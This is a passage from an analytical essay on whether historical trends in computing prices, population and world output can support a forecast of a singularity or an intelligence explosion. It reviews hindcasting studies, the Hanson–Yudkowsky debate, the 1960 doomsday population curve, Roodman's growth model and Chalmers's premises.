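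The third cause is that companies have good reason to pay for research into alternatives as a paradigm nears its limit. By Kurzweil's account, engineers in the 1950s kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and maintain the vacuum. By then, transistors already had a market in portable radios. The incentive explains why people look for a successor, but finding one also depends on what physics allows.

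Part of the curve also has a rival explanation. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip company Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who suggested that Moore's law is just "a set of industry expectations and goals". On this view, companies keep to the schedule because they expect their competitors to. Yudkowsky similarly suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research budget to stay on the curve, which would make progress look smooth even if the difficulty of the work increased unevenly. Kurzweil thinks the cause is more fundamental. The price record fits both explanations, but they predict different outcomes if the industry abandoned its targets while its tools kept improving.

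Even if all three of Kurzweil's causes are real, they don't determine a date. Without the price record, they would be consistent with a Singularity in 2045, in 2145 or never. Feedback from knowledge to more knowledge can produce exponential growth, double exponential growth or a finite-time singularity, depending on its strength. Kurzweil relies partly on past trends to choose between these, and takes his dates from the same trends. Fermi, by contrast, calculated before his experiment that the reactor would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. Kurzweil can't make such a calculation because his only measurement of the feedback is the curve itself. In this sense he is arguing from trends, even though he names causes.

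### How well trends predict without a mechanism

A forecast can be reliable even if nobody knows why it works. Sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. Hindcasting can test whether technology trends are reliable in this way. The forecaster makes a forecast using only the data available by some past year, then compares it with what happened.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used this method to test six proposed laws on 62 technologies. One was a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Another, proposed by Theodore Wright in 1936, did best. In Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. According to the summary quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecasting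 horizon, at about 2.5 per cent a year, so the logarithmic error roughly quadruples when the horizon doubles.

Later tests found little difference between the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that their errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, with Wright's law only slightly ahead. We would expect this if production grows exponentially. Suppose cost falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of production, and production doubles every two years. Both laws then predict a 20 per cent fall every two years. But if weak demand stretched the doubling time to four years, Wright's law would predict half the pace of improvement, while Moore's law would still predict a 20 per cent fall every two years. A forecaster can therefore do well for decades with either law and still not know what would happen if production growth slowed.

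Farmer and Lafond carried out the most detailed test of Moore's law. They kept the 53 technologies with clear improvement and repeatedly calculated the average rate of change over five years, then extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts. They treated each year's change in the logarithm of cost as an average fall plus a random shock that later years do not undo. In the simplest version of their model, the expected squared error is proportional to

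h + h²/m,

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from shocks that pile up. The second comes from getting the slope slightly wrong, which matters more the further we extend the line. If m is 5, the sum is 1.2 one year ahead and 100 twenty years ahead, so the typical error becomes about nine times as large.

The actual errors grew at about this rate but were larger throughout, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, their formula matched the size of the errors well over nearly the whole twenty years. They found that technologies sometimes depart from their trends, but too slightly and too rarely to make forecasting useless. Experts have sometimes done worse than the formula, as when they underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor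 of about three for several decades.

This supports Kurzweil's method, and it also shows how wide his margins of error should be. The table shows the results of applying Farmer and Lafond's corrected formula to their 38 years of transistor prices. The last column converts the uncertainty about price into uncertainty about when the price will reach a given level.

| Years ahead | Predicted fall in price | 95 per cent range | Approximate margin in time |
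|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150-fold | 16-fold to 1,400-fold | 5 years either way |
| 20 | 22,000-fold | 630-fold to 770,000-fold | 7 years either way |
| 40 | 490 million-fold | 1.4 million-fold to 170 billion-fold | 12 years either way |

If computing prices behave like transistor prices, a forecast made in 2005 for 2045 should have a margin of about twelve years on either side. That would still be a remarkable forecast, since a Singularity in 2057 would matter about as much as one in 2045. But the margin covers only the price, not Kurzweil's uncertainty about brains and software. It also assumes that the formula works over 40 years, twice the longest period in the test.

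The test was easier than real forecasting in one respect, because Farmer and Lafond used the complete records to decide which technologies were improving. A forecaster halfway through a record could not know which ones would continue to improve. Even with this advantage, forecasts more than eleven years ahead tended to be slightly too optimistic. Most of the evidence also comes from outside computing. By a count of their list, 39 of the 53 technologies are chemicals or metals, and only four are electronic components or storage devices. These four matter most to Kurzweil's thesis, and they belong to the fast-improving group, whose costs also fluctuate more from year to year.

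Farmer and Lafond also extended constant rates of improvement, so their success does not support the shrinking doubling times in Kurzweil's formula. They do mention studies in which computing improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less. They forecast only product costs, and we cannot infer from a correct forecast of transistor prices what people will be able to do with large numbers of transistors.

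Defenders of trends can also point to the many people who have wrongly predicted the end of Moore's law. These sceptics often reasoned from a mechanism, such as a physical limit on how small a transistor can be, and extending a straight line would have given a better forecast. Kurzweil was one of them. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019, but chipmakers have continued to fit more of them on a chip since then. Knowing about an obstacle is not enough to date the end of a trend, because engineers may find a way round it. But Yudkowsky notes that a similar law, for the speed at which a processor carries out one step after another, did break down in 2004, while transistor density continued to grow. Someone who extended both trends in 2003 would have been right about density and wrong about speed, and could not have told from the trends alone which forecast would fail.

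### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In a series of blog posts in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how suddenly machine intelligence would change the world. Much of their disagreement was about whether to base the forecast on past growth or on reasoning about causes. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper quotes Hanson's posts at length but describes the exchange only from Yudkowsky's side.

Hanson argued for what psychologists call the outside view. You can predict when you will finish your Christmas shopping more accurately by remembering when you finished last year than by imagining this year's shopping in detail. In experiments, people who imagined more detail became more optimistic and less accurate. Hanson therefore compared the Singularity with earlier accelerations, such as the beginnings of farming and industry, and expected the next one to resemble them. From this comparison he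 forecast an economy that doubles in a week to a month. He distrusted theories invented specially for a distant future, because new abstractions are easy to make up. He wanted people to show first that an abstraction was useful for things we know well.

Yudkowsky replied with an argument from economics, the Lucas critique. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relationship known as the Phillips curve. When the US Federal Reserve tried to reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation, employers and workers began to expect inflation and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that the curve had depended on the policy in force when people measured it. Yudkowsky thinks curves of technological progress depend in the same way on human researchers. Human brains have stayed much the same throughout the history of technology, so its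 growth curves do not show what would happen if researchers had faster or better minds.

Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil in person about a chart on which the price of computing kept falling at its old pace even after $1,000 bought a billion times the power of a human brain. He wanted to know why the pace would stay the same once such minds existed. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep the trend going, and seemed to suggest that the work might become harder as fast as the researchers became more capable. Yudkowsky warns against treating an impromptu answer as Kurzweil's settled view, but Kurzweil's 2005 book gives machine intelligence much the same role.

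This answer requires a coincidence. The difficulty of improving computers would have to start rising faster just when machines took over the research, and by just enough to cancel out their greater ability. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine researchers who think a million times faster than people, so that they get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. It would be strange if they still needed eighteen months to design and build the next generation of chips. Waiting for experiments and factories would keep progress from speeding up anywhere near a millionfold, but we have no reason to think it would prevent any speedup at all.

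Hanson's objection still applies to the size of the effect. Nobody can observe the "difficulty" of research directly, and Yudkowsky admits that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions. He lists past cases of growth that behave very differently. For example, multiplying the computing power of a chess program adds a roughly constant number of points to its rating, whereas Intel's chips improved faster than its spending on research and factories grew. He proposes looking for one causal model that explains all these cases, but presents this as an open problem.

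The Lucas critique is a good reason to expect Kurzweil's curve to change when machines do most of the research, but it doesn't give the size of the change. Hanson's comparison does give a number, and his list of past accelerations includes one case where the minds changed, the appearance of humans about two million years ago. But one case is too few to show how growth depends on the kind of minds that produce it.

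## Whether past data can support a forecast of a break

Past data can suggest a future break in three ways. The curve that fits the data best may go to infinity at a finite date. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", a 1960 paper, used such a curve for world population. A steady trend may also be approaching a level at which something new happens, as Kurzweil argues. Finally, history may contain earlier breaks that make another one likely, as Hanson argues.

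### The population forecast of 1960

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted in *Science* that the human population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as before. They had fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958.

They had a reason to expect such a curve. In most species, a denser population leaves each animal less to eat, so growth slows and the numbers follow an S-curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that people are different because they communicate. The more people there are, the better they can cooperate against nature, so the growth rate should rise with some power of the population N. The best fit was

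N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. The 0.87 puts the infinity in mid-November, with a margin of 5.5 years either way. Because the power 0.99 is so close to 1, the population roughly doubles every time half of the remaining years have passed. The growth of N is then proportional to about N², well above the borderline exponent of 1.

The curve typically differed from the 24 estimates by only about 7 per cent. Von Foerster and his colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date by applying the equation to the evidence of their own day. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. By 1960 the curve had to be extended by only 4 per cent to reach the date.

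The table compares the curve with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year.

| Year | Curve | UN estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2020 | 28.6 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | 479 billion | 8.3 billion (projected) |

For more than thirty years, the population forecast seemed too low. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, the mathematician Brad Willms notes that population was still above the forecast curve in 1994, halfway to the predicted date. As of October 2026, a month before that date, the forecast is certainly wrong.

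The population growth rate showed the break earlier than the size of the population did. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a study for the charitable funder then called Open Philanthropy, reports that the rate peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968. The curve implied 1.7 per cent for that year and 2.1 per cent for 1980, by which time the actual rate had fallen to about 1.8. Population was still above the curve in 1980 because of earlier growth, and did not fall clearly below it until the late 1990s. A close fit to the level of a quantity can therefore hide a break that is already under way.

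Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe the population would become infinite. He and his colleagues wanted to show that people had to control population growth, and they proposed cutting the average family to just over two children. The United Nations now puts the world average at about 2.25 births per woman.

### Why the curve fitted, and why it stopped

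In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer derived the hyperbola from two assumptions. The first is that any number of people can use an idea without using it up, so a larger population makes more discoveries and everyone benefits from each. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until technology can feed no more people.

Suppose 100 million people improve farming enough each year to feed 0.05 per cent more people. A billion people have ten times as many ideas, so they improve it enough to feed 0.5 per cent more each year. If population always grows to match the food supply, its growth rate is proportional to its size. The 1960 curve gives roughly the same two growth rates for populations of these sizes.

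Kremer tested the idea on societies that had no contact with one another, such as those that rising seas cut off at the end of the last ice age. The societies that started with more people later had faster technological change and population growth. This is better evidence than the fit of the curve because it compares several cases and tests the proposed cause separately from the world total.

The feedback depended on people having more children when output rose. In the twentieth century, parents in richer countries had fewer children, so output kept growing without a proportionate increase in population. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this change explains two facts that seem to conflict: growth in total world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate for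 about 150 years.

Von Foerster and his colleagues also offered a mechanism, but it included only the effect of population size on growth and left out parents' choices, the factor that changed. Kremer at least identifies the condition the curve depends on, so someone watching birth rates could have seen that the curve was failing while population was still above it.

### Replacing people with output

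If people stopped having more children as they grew richer, population may have become the wrong quantity to measure. Roodman used gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because he thinks it better reflects the capacity for innovation. His series starts in 10,000 BC at 1.6 billion dollars in 1990 prices, based on 4 million people living on 400 dollars a year each, and reaches 73.6 trillion in 2019.

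He assumed that the growth rate is proportional to output raised to a power B. B is therefore one less than the exponent a discussed earlier, so any B above zero produces a finite-time singularity. He added random shocks whose effects persist, so that a plague or a war changes the whole later path. In the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he puts B at about 0.55. Starting from 2019, half of the simulated paths reach infinity by 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way. The chance that a path never reaches infinity is 1 in 10^69.

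The date is close to Kurzweil's 2045, even though Roodman used no data on computing. But his probabilities depend on the equation being right, and his own test is evidence against it. He repeatedly fitted the model to the data up to one date and simulated output at the next. If the equation were right, the actual figures would be scattered evenly among the simulated ones. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 per cent of the simulations, and all four figures since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Growth in the nineteenth century seems to have broken with the earlier pattern, and recent growth has fallen short of it.

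The world economy has continued to grow more slowly than Roodman's model implies. A smooth curve with his exponent that reaches infinity in 2047 implies growth of over 6 per cent a year in 2019 and over 8 per cent in 2026, while actual growth has been about 3 per cent. Random shocks could explain some slow years, but the gap widens every year that growth stays at that rate.

Roodman also shows that ordinary economic theory can produce a curve like this. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skill and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling labour, capital and skill doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. The next generation can invest four times as much, so each of the four grows from two units to six, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, output rises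 49-fold. Economists who predict steady growth usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much a society invests in it.

David Roodman's model projects infinite output, but he does not expect that to happen. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, the model projected a collapse instead. In the abstract of *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he takes the infinities as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, so a wide range of futures is possible. The evidence supports this conclusion better than it supports a specific date for a singularity, which is a much stronger claim.

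### How good are the early figures?

There is no reliable data for most of the thousands of years over which the hyperbola is supposed to hold. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he finds almost no evidence that this continued an older acceleration. He thinks a one-off transition from slow to fast growth fits the data at least as well.

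Paul Christiano, who disagrees with Garfinkel about the wider conclusion, accepts that the pattern before 1500 depends heavily on the population in year 1. Figures published by Equitable Growth, a research organisation in Washington, put the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in year 1 and 425 million in 1500. The second row of the table shows how the pattern changes if the true figure for year 1 was 50% higher.

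| Population in year 1 | Doubling time before year 1 | Doubling time from year 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 1,850 years | 1,130 years |
| 255 million | 1,670 years | 2,040 years |

Growth accelerated with the published figure but slowed with the higher one. Christiano thinks the real error could easily be larger than the difference between the two. The 1960 curve gives only 95 million people for year 1, so its close fit also depended on which estimates von Foerster and his colleagues collected.

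Roodman replied that Garfinkel was mostly testing the wrong claim. Kremer's model has a growth rate proportional to population, which means B = 1, but any B above zero still produces a singularity. This is correct, but it doesn't establish the forecast. When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population up to 1700, he got a range for B of roughly −0.2 to 0.5, and values at or below zero produce no singularity. Even that range depends on assuming that the early population figures are accurate.

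Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration, partly because a single curve needs fewer assumptions than several separate growth periods, and partly because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answers that a transition lasting a few centuries would also look like acceleration. Data from within one transition therefore cannot show whether it is part of a longer curve. Garfinkel adds that the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas may have caused much of the early population growth after 1500.

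Christiano's conclusion from this history about another acceleration is "maybe, maybe not". He considers this an important change of view for anyone who had assumed the future would resemble the recent past. The history gives us reason to take a possible break seriously, but not to expect one in the 2040s.

### When a trend reaches a threshold

A forecast of a break does not need an unusual curve. If a glass of water in a freezer cools by one degree a minute and is now at 8 °C, it will reach 0 °C in eight minutes if the trend continues. As with the pan of boiling water, the readings do not show what will happen then. Water will start to freeze, but vodka could give the same readings and would still be liquid below −20 °C.

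Kurzweil's argument for 2045 has this form. His price curve corresponds to the thermometer readings, and his billionfold ratio of new computing power to human brains corresponds to 0 °C. A smooth curve makes it possible to forecast when the threshold will be reached, but however many decades it covers, it contains no information about what happens there.

Intercontinental missiles show that an argument of this kind can work. When the Soviet Union tested the first one in August 1957, the shortest time a weapon needed to travel between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the speed of bombers, but Grace (2020), in the AI Impacts report *Discontinuous progress in history*, argues that someone following rocket development could have.

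A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed when its engines stop. To cross the Atlantic at its narrowest, it needs a speed of very roughly 7,000 knots, many times that of a bomber. Rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds, so a forecaster could predict that rockets would become useful across the ocean once they reached that speed, and that the record would then jump.

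The trend in rocket speeds indicated when rockets would reach the threshold speed, and ballistics gave both that speed and what would happen once they reached it. Kurzweil has a suitable trend, but his threshold is an estimate of the brain's computing power multiplied by a number he chose. He also has nothing as well tested as ballistics to connect a given amount of computing with a given change in the world.

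Our knowledge of freezing also comes from past data, but people have watched water freeze countless times, and nobody has watched a society acquire machines that match people at everything. Machines have overtaken people at single tasks, but these cases are poor guides. Computers passed the best human chess players in the 1990s, and Grace describes progress in computer chess as so smooth that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stands out. But chess programs do not design better chess programs, so we can't learn from them what happens when machines can do the research, which is what matters for a singularity.

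### Hanson's growth modes

Past breaks could support a forecast of the next one if they were similar enough to it. Hanson first circulated *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* in 1998 and revised it in 2000. The table lists the doubling times of his three eras, which he calls growth modes, and the doubling time a fourth mode would have if growth sped up as much as it did with farming or industry.

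| Mode | Doubling time | Speed compared with the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

Hanson (2000) says that this pattern "weakly" suggests a new mode within the next century. He estimates the timing from the earlier modes, each of which multiplied world output by a few hundred before the next took over. On Roodman's figures, output grew about a hundredfold between 1820 and 2019. If it continues to double every 19 years, as it did after 2000, it will reach 200 times its 1820 level by 2038 and 500 times by 2063. Kurzweil's 2045 is one of many dates within that period.

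The past data support such a forecast only weakly, because three modes provide only two transitions. If we treat the two speed-ups as random draws from a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the usual formula for predicting a third draw gives a 95 per cent range of about 50 minutes to 12 years for the next doubling time. At the slow end, the next mode would be slower than the one it replaced. The similarity between the two speed-up ratios could easily be due to chance.

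The 6.3-year doubling time is doubtful because it is the limit that the fitted industrial mode approaches, and the world economy has never grown that fast. A newspaper article that Afflictor reposted as *Are We Nearing A Dramatic Moment In Economic History?* says that output has doubled about every 15 years since the Second World War. With that figure, the industrial economy grew only 61 times as fast as the farming economy, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of three months rather than 16 days.

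The early figures are also as uncertain for Hanson as for Roodman, and Hanson must estimate more quantities from them, since each mode needs its own growth rate and starting point. Roodman adds that he has seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in separate bursts. Without one, we cannot say what ends a mode, and nobody has explained why output would have to grow a few hundredfold before a new one could begin.

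Roodman also points out that if the next mode doubles output in days, output will have grown a few hundredfold within months, and a still faster mode should follow. The doubling times shrink so quickly that Hanson's series of exponentials, extended far enough, reaches infinity at a finite date, as the hyperbola does.

### Jumps in technology

Individual technologies offer many more cases. AI Impacts examined 38 historical trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the power of explosives. For each new record, it extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and counted how many years of progress the record represented. If a bridge improves the record by as much as the old trend would have in 150 years, it is a 150-year discontinuity, meaning a jump in level.

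Grace's team found ten events that clearly put a trend more than a century ahead of its earlier pace, and 53 others that were smaller or less certain. About a third of the trends contained at least one of the large, clear jumps. On average, a trend had a 0.1 per cent chance of such a jump in any year, or about 2 per cent over twenty years. Grace warns that the team chose trends because people suspected jumps in them, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower.

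By definition, no one could have predicted these events by extrapolating the trend that jumped, but other evidence could sometimes have supported a forecast, as the table of examples from Grace's account shows. The table's last column is an interpretation of the history she gives.

| Event | Record before | Record after | Possible advance warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | 13 metres high | 62.5 metres | None known |
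| Paris Gun, First World War | Shells reached about 1 mile up | 25 miles | None from the altitude record |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of the fastest liners | About 4 times as fast | Rising range and speed of aircraft |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Twice the power of TNT, by weight | About 4,500 times | Physics of nuclear fission |
| Superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Worked up to about 30 kelvin | Over 90 kelvin | None, and theory seemed to rule it out |

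Aircraft and missiles are the clearest cases where watching trends works. In both, the new technology was improving faster than the old one but could not cross the ocean until it reached a minimum range. A thousand years of data on explosives would not have helped predict the atomic bomb, but a physicist who understood chain reactions could have foreseen a very large jump in explosive power. Superconductors show the risk of relying on theory alone, because physicists wrongly believed that the accepted explanation ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin.

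The study also shows that the size of a "jump" depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential fitted to the size of British warships. But warship growth had been closer to a hyperbola that reached infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. In this case, growth then paused instead of following the hyperbola. The *Great Eastern* was a commercial failure, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

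Jumps often came with lasting changes in the growth rate. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of pace, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. A clear jump in AI would therefore be some reason to expect faster progress afterwards, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. This pattern would not help anyone predict when a jump would occur.

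### Extending the curve past the arrival of AI

Yudkowsky's objection that growth curves depend on human researchers applies to all these trends, jumps and growth modes. In his 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he noted that extending Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about 2099 contradicts the strong claim of an intelligence explosion.

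The curve does not show a break caused by AI, whether or not the pace of research changes when AI takes over. If the pace changes, the old curve describes conditions that no longer exist, and its later values are not a forecast of anything. If the pace stays the same, the curve remains valid but continues smoothly, with no break.

Kurzweil could accept that the curve is smooth, as he did in his reply to Kelly, and argue instead that the break comes when the curve reaches a threshold. He would then need something other than the curve to explain why the world changes at that level.

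A defender could instead use the trend only to predict when AI will arrive. People will do most of the research until then, so the old curve should hold. The defender would then rely on Good's argument about machines that design machines to predict what happens afterwards. The missile example likewise uses a trend to predict the timing and a theory to predict the consequence.

If AI takes over research gradually, the curve will start to bend before the date being forecast, but the resulting error may be small. In Moravec's equations, with computing power doubling every two years at first, someone who extended the early exponential would forecast the date when computers match people's contribution to research only two years too late. It is still harder to determine how much computing power, or how high a score on some test, amounts to AI that can do the research.

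If we accept this reply, it helps Kurzweil with only one of his two dates. He expects machines to reach the human level in 2029, and people will have done most of the research up to then. But he gets 2045 by extending the same price curve for another sixteen years, during which, by his own account, machines at or above the human level will be improving the computers. If they do research faster than we do, the billionfold threshold should come earlier than the curve implies, and the past data do not show how much earlier.

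## The premises of an intelligence explosion

Anyone who uses Kurzweil's price curve only to predict when AI will arrive needs a separate argument for what happens next. I. J. Good's 1965 argument uses no historical data, so it would be no stronger or weaker if computing prices had stopped falling in 1990.

Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". Such a machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it can design better machines than people can. If people designed it, it is itself a machine that people can design, so it can design one better than itself. The new machine is a still better designer, and the same reasoning applies to it.

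An intelligence explosion requires each machine to be better than its maker, but it also depends on the size of the improvements. Improvements can continue forever and still stay below a fixed limit, as the numbers 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on always increase but never reach 1.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into a formal argument. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average person, and by "AI+" one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues as follows:

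1. There will be AI, before long, absent defeaters. (Equivalence premise.)
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after, absent defeaters. (Extension premise.)
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after, absent defeaters. (Amplification premise.)
4. So there will be AI++, before too long, absent defeaters.

A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers does not count everything that could prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make his conclusion almost trivial.

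Chalmers was deliberately vague about dates, using "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He distrusted forecasts based on hardware trends because he thought the history of AI showed that software was the main obstacle. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. Philosophers such as John Searle object that an emulation might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers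 avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since machines that act superintelligently would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. The objection that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck to produce human intelligence is harder to answer.

He defends the amplification premise by mathematical induction, which proves a claim for a whole series by proving it for the first member and showing that if it holds for one member, it holds for the next. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, and let the difference in intelligence between them count as a significant step. Suppose that any machine significantly more intelligent than its creator can make something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could make. Then AI₁ can make AI₂, AI₂ can make AI₃, and so on. If each step adds 10 per cent, and superintelligence means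 a hundred times human intelligence, 49 steps are enough. The assumption has to hold only for those steps and for one type of machine.

### Methods that can be extended

The extension premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and produces more intelligent systems when improved. Biological reproduction has produced all human-level intelligence so far, but it is not extendible, because parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing. People who create AI by machine learning, however, can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training.

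Brain emulation may not be extendible, because a more accurate emulation only behaves more like the person it copies. This is a problem for Kurzweil, who expected to get the software of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain. He can answer that he wanted to learn the brain's methods, not just copy its cells, and that engineers who understood those methods could improve them. Chalmers agrees that emulations could help by running faster, working in large groups or teaching researchers how thought works. But all these routes past the human level require something besides better copying, so trends in brain scanning cannot be used to predict when machines will pass that level.

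Trained neural networks fit the premise better because developers can already improve them in several ways. But a network that learns mostly by imitating people may need another source of examples once it matches their ability.

Chalmers also considers enhancing human brains, which is close to Kurzweil's 2024 definition of the Singularity as people merging with AI. He expects enhancement to be at best a first stage of an intelligence explosion, because the biological part would limit the speed of the whole system and perhaps its design. On his account, an intelligence explosion and a merger of people with machines could each happen without the other.

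*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Walsh's objection that believers in a singularity often place the threshold for an intelligence explosion near human intelligence, as though that level were special. Chalmers's argument doesn't require it to be special. It would be a coincidence if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of possible intelligence, and he allows that a system well below the human level could start an explosion if it was good enough at improving itself. He infers that we are above the threshold from our apparent ability to write programs that could outdo us, but he doesn't show it.

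### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers considers his most crucial assumption to be what he calls the proportionality thesis, that gains in intelligence always bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If returns diminish, a 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

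Every machine in the series is more intelligent than its creator, as Good said, but intelligence rises by only about 21 per cent over the infinite series. The table compares this series with other patterns that also begin with a 10 per cent gain.

| Gain in successive generations | After 10 generations | After 100 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.6-fold | 13,781-fold | none |
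| 10%, 9%, 8.1%, … (each nine-tenths of the last) | 1.9-fold | 2.65-fold | 2.65-fold |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33-fold | 1.67-fold | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, … (each half of the last) | 1.21-fold | 1.21-fold | 1.21-fold |

Even a gradual fall in returns can prevent an explosion. If each gain is nine-tenths of the one before, intelligence never triples. In the third row, intelligence grows without limit but takes more than 600 generations to double, so unlimited growth is not enough for an explosion.

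Chalmers thinks returns are more likely to increase than diminish. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence should lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger. He points out that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, and doesn't show that returns stay high over many generations. He adds that Chalmers switches between intelligence and design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. It is also unclear whether Turing's machines could design anything, or whether his advantage in design ability was small. These criticisms are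 correct and leave the thesis with little evidence, but they don't show that it is false, because Thorstad also has no measurements of how well machines improve machines.

### Rescaling intelligence

The percentages in the table also depend on a scale for measuring intelligence, and there is no agreed scale. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one.

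Suppose a person scores 100 and each generation of machines scores 10 per cent more than the last, so the machines score 110, 121, 133 and so on. The same machines could be measured by the base-10 logarithm of the score, which gives the person 2 and the machines 2.04, 2.08, 2.12 and so on. On this scale the first gain is 2.1 per cent and the percentages keep shrinking, so proportionality fails. A machine with a hundred times the human score appears after 49 generations on the first scale and after nearly 4,800 on the second.

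Rescaling can also create an explosion. We could score each machine in the series that levels off at 1.21 as one divided by its distance from that limit. The score would then roughly double every generation forever, even though the machines were hardly improving.

Chalmers answers that the scale must agree with our intuitive sense of intelligence. This rules out absurd scales, but we cannot judge by intuition whether one machine is twice or ten times as intelligent as another. He therefore also gives a version of the argument that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying capacity G, where an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also requires a capacity H that we care about and that rises whenever G rises far enough. For example, G could be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can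 create systems with more G than they have, absent defeaters G will explode and H will rise with it.

Thorstad agrees with Chalmers about this in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety. If machines improved far beyond people on a hundred different tests of reasoning, it would not be very reassuring to hear that the tests don't measure intelligence.

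This version makes the argument easier to test, because we can observe whether better programmers create better programmers. But it still needs a scale for G, and the link between G and H can be very weak. If H rises with the logarithm of G, exponential growth in G produces only linear growth in H. Chalmers finds it more plausible that G would bring scientific ability than happiness, although better designers might at least be able to create happier systems.

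### The speed explosion

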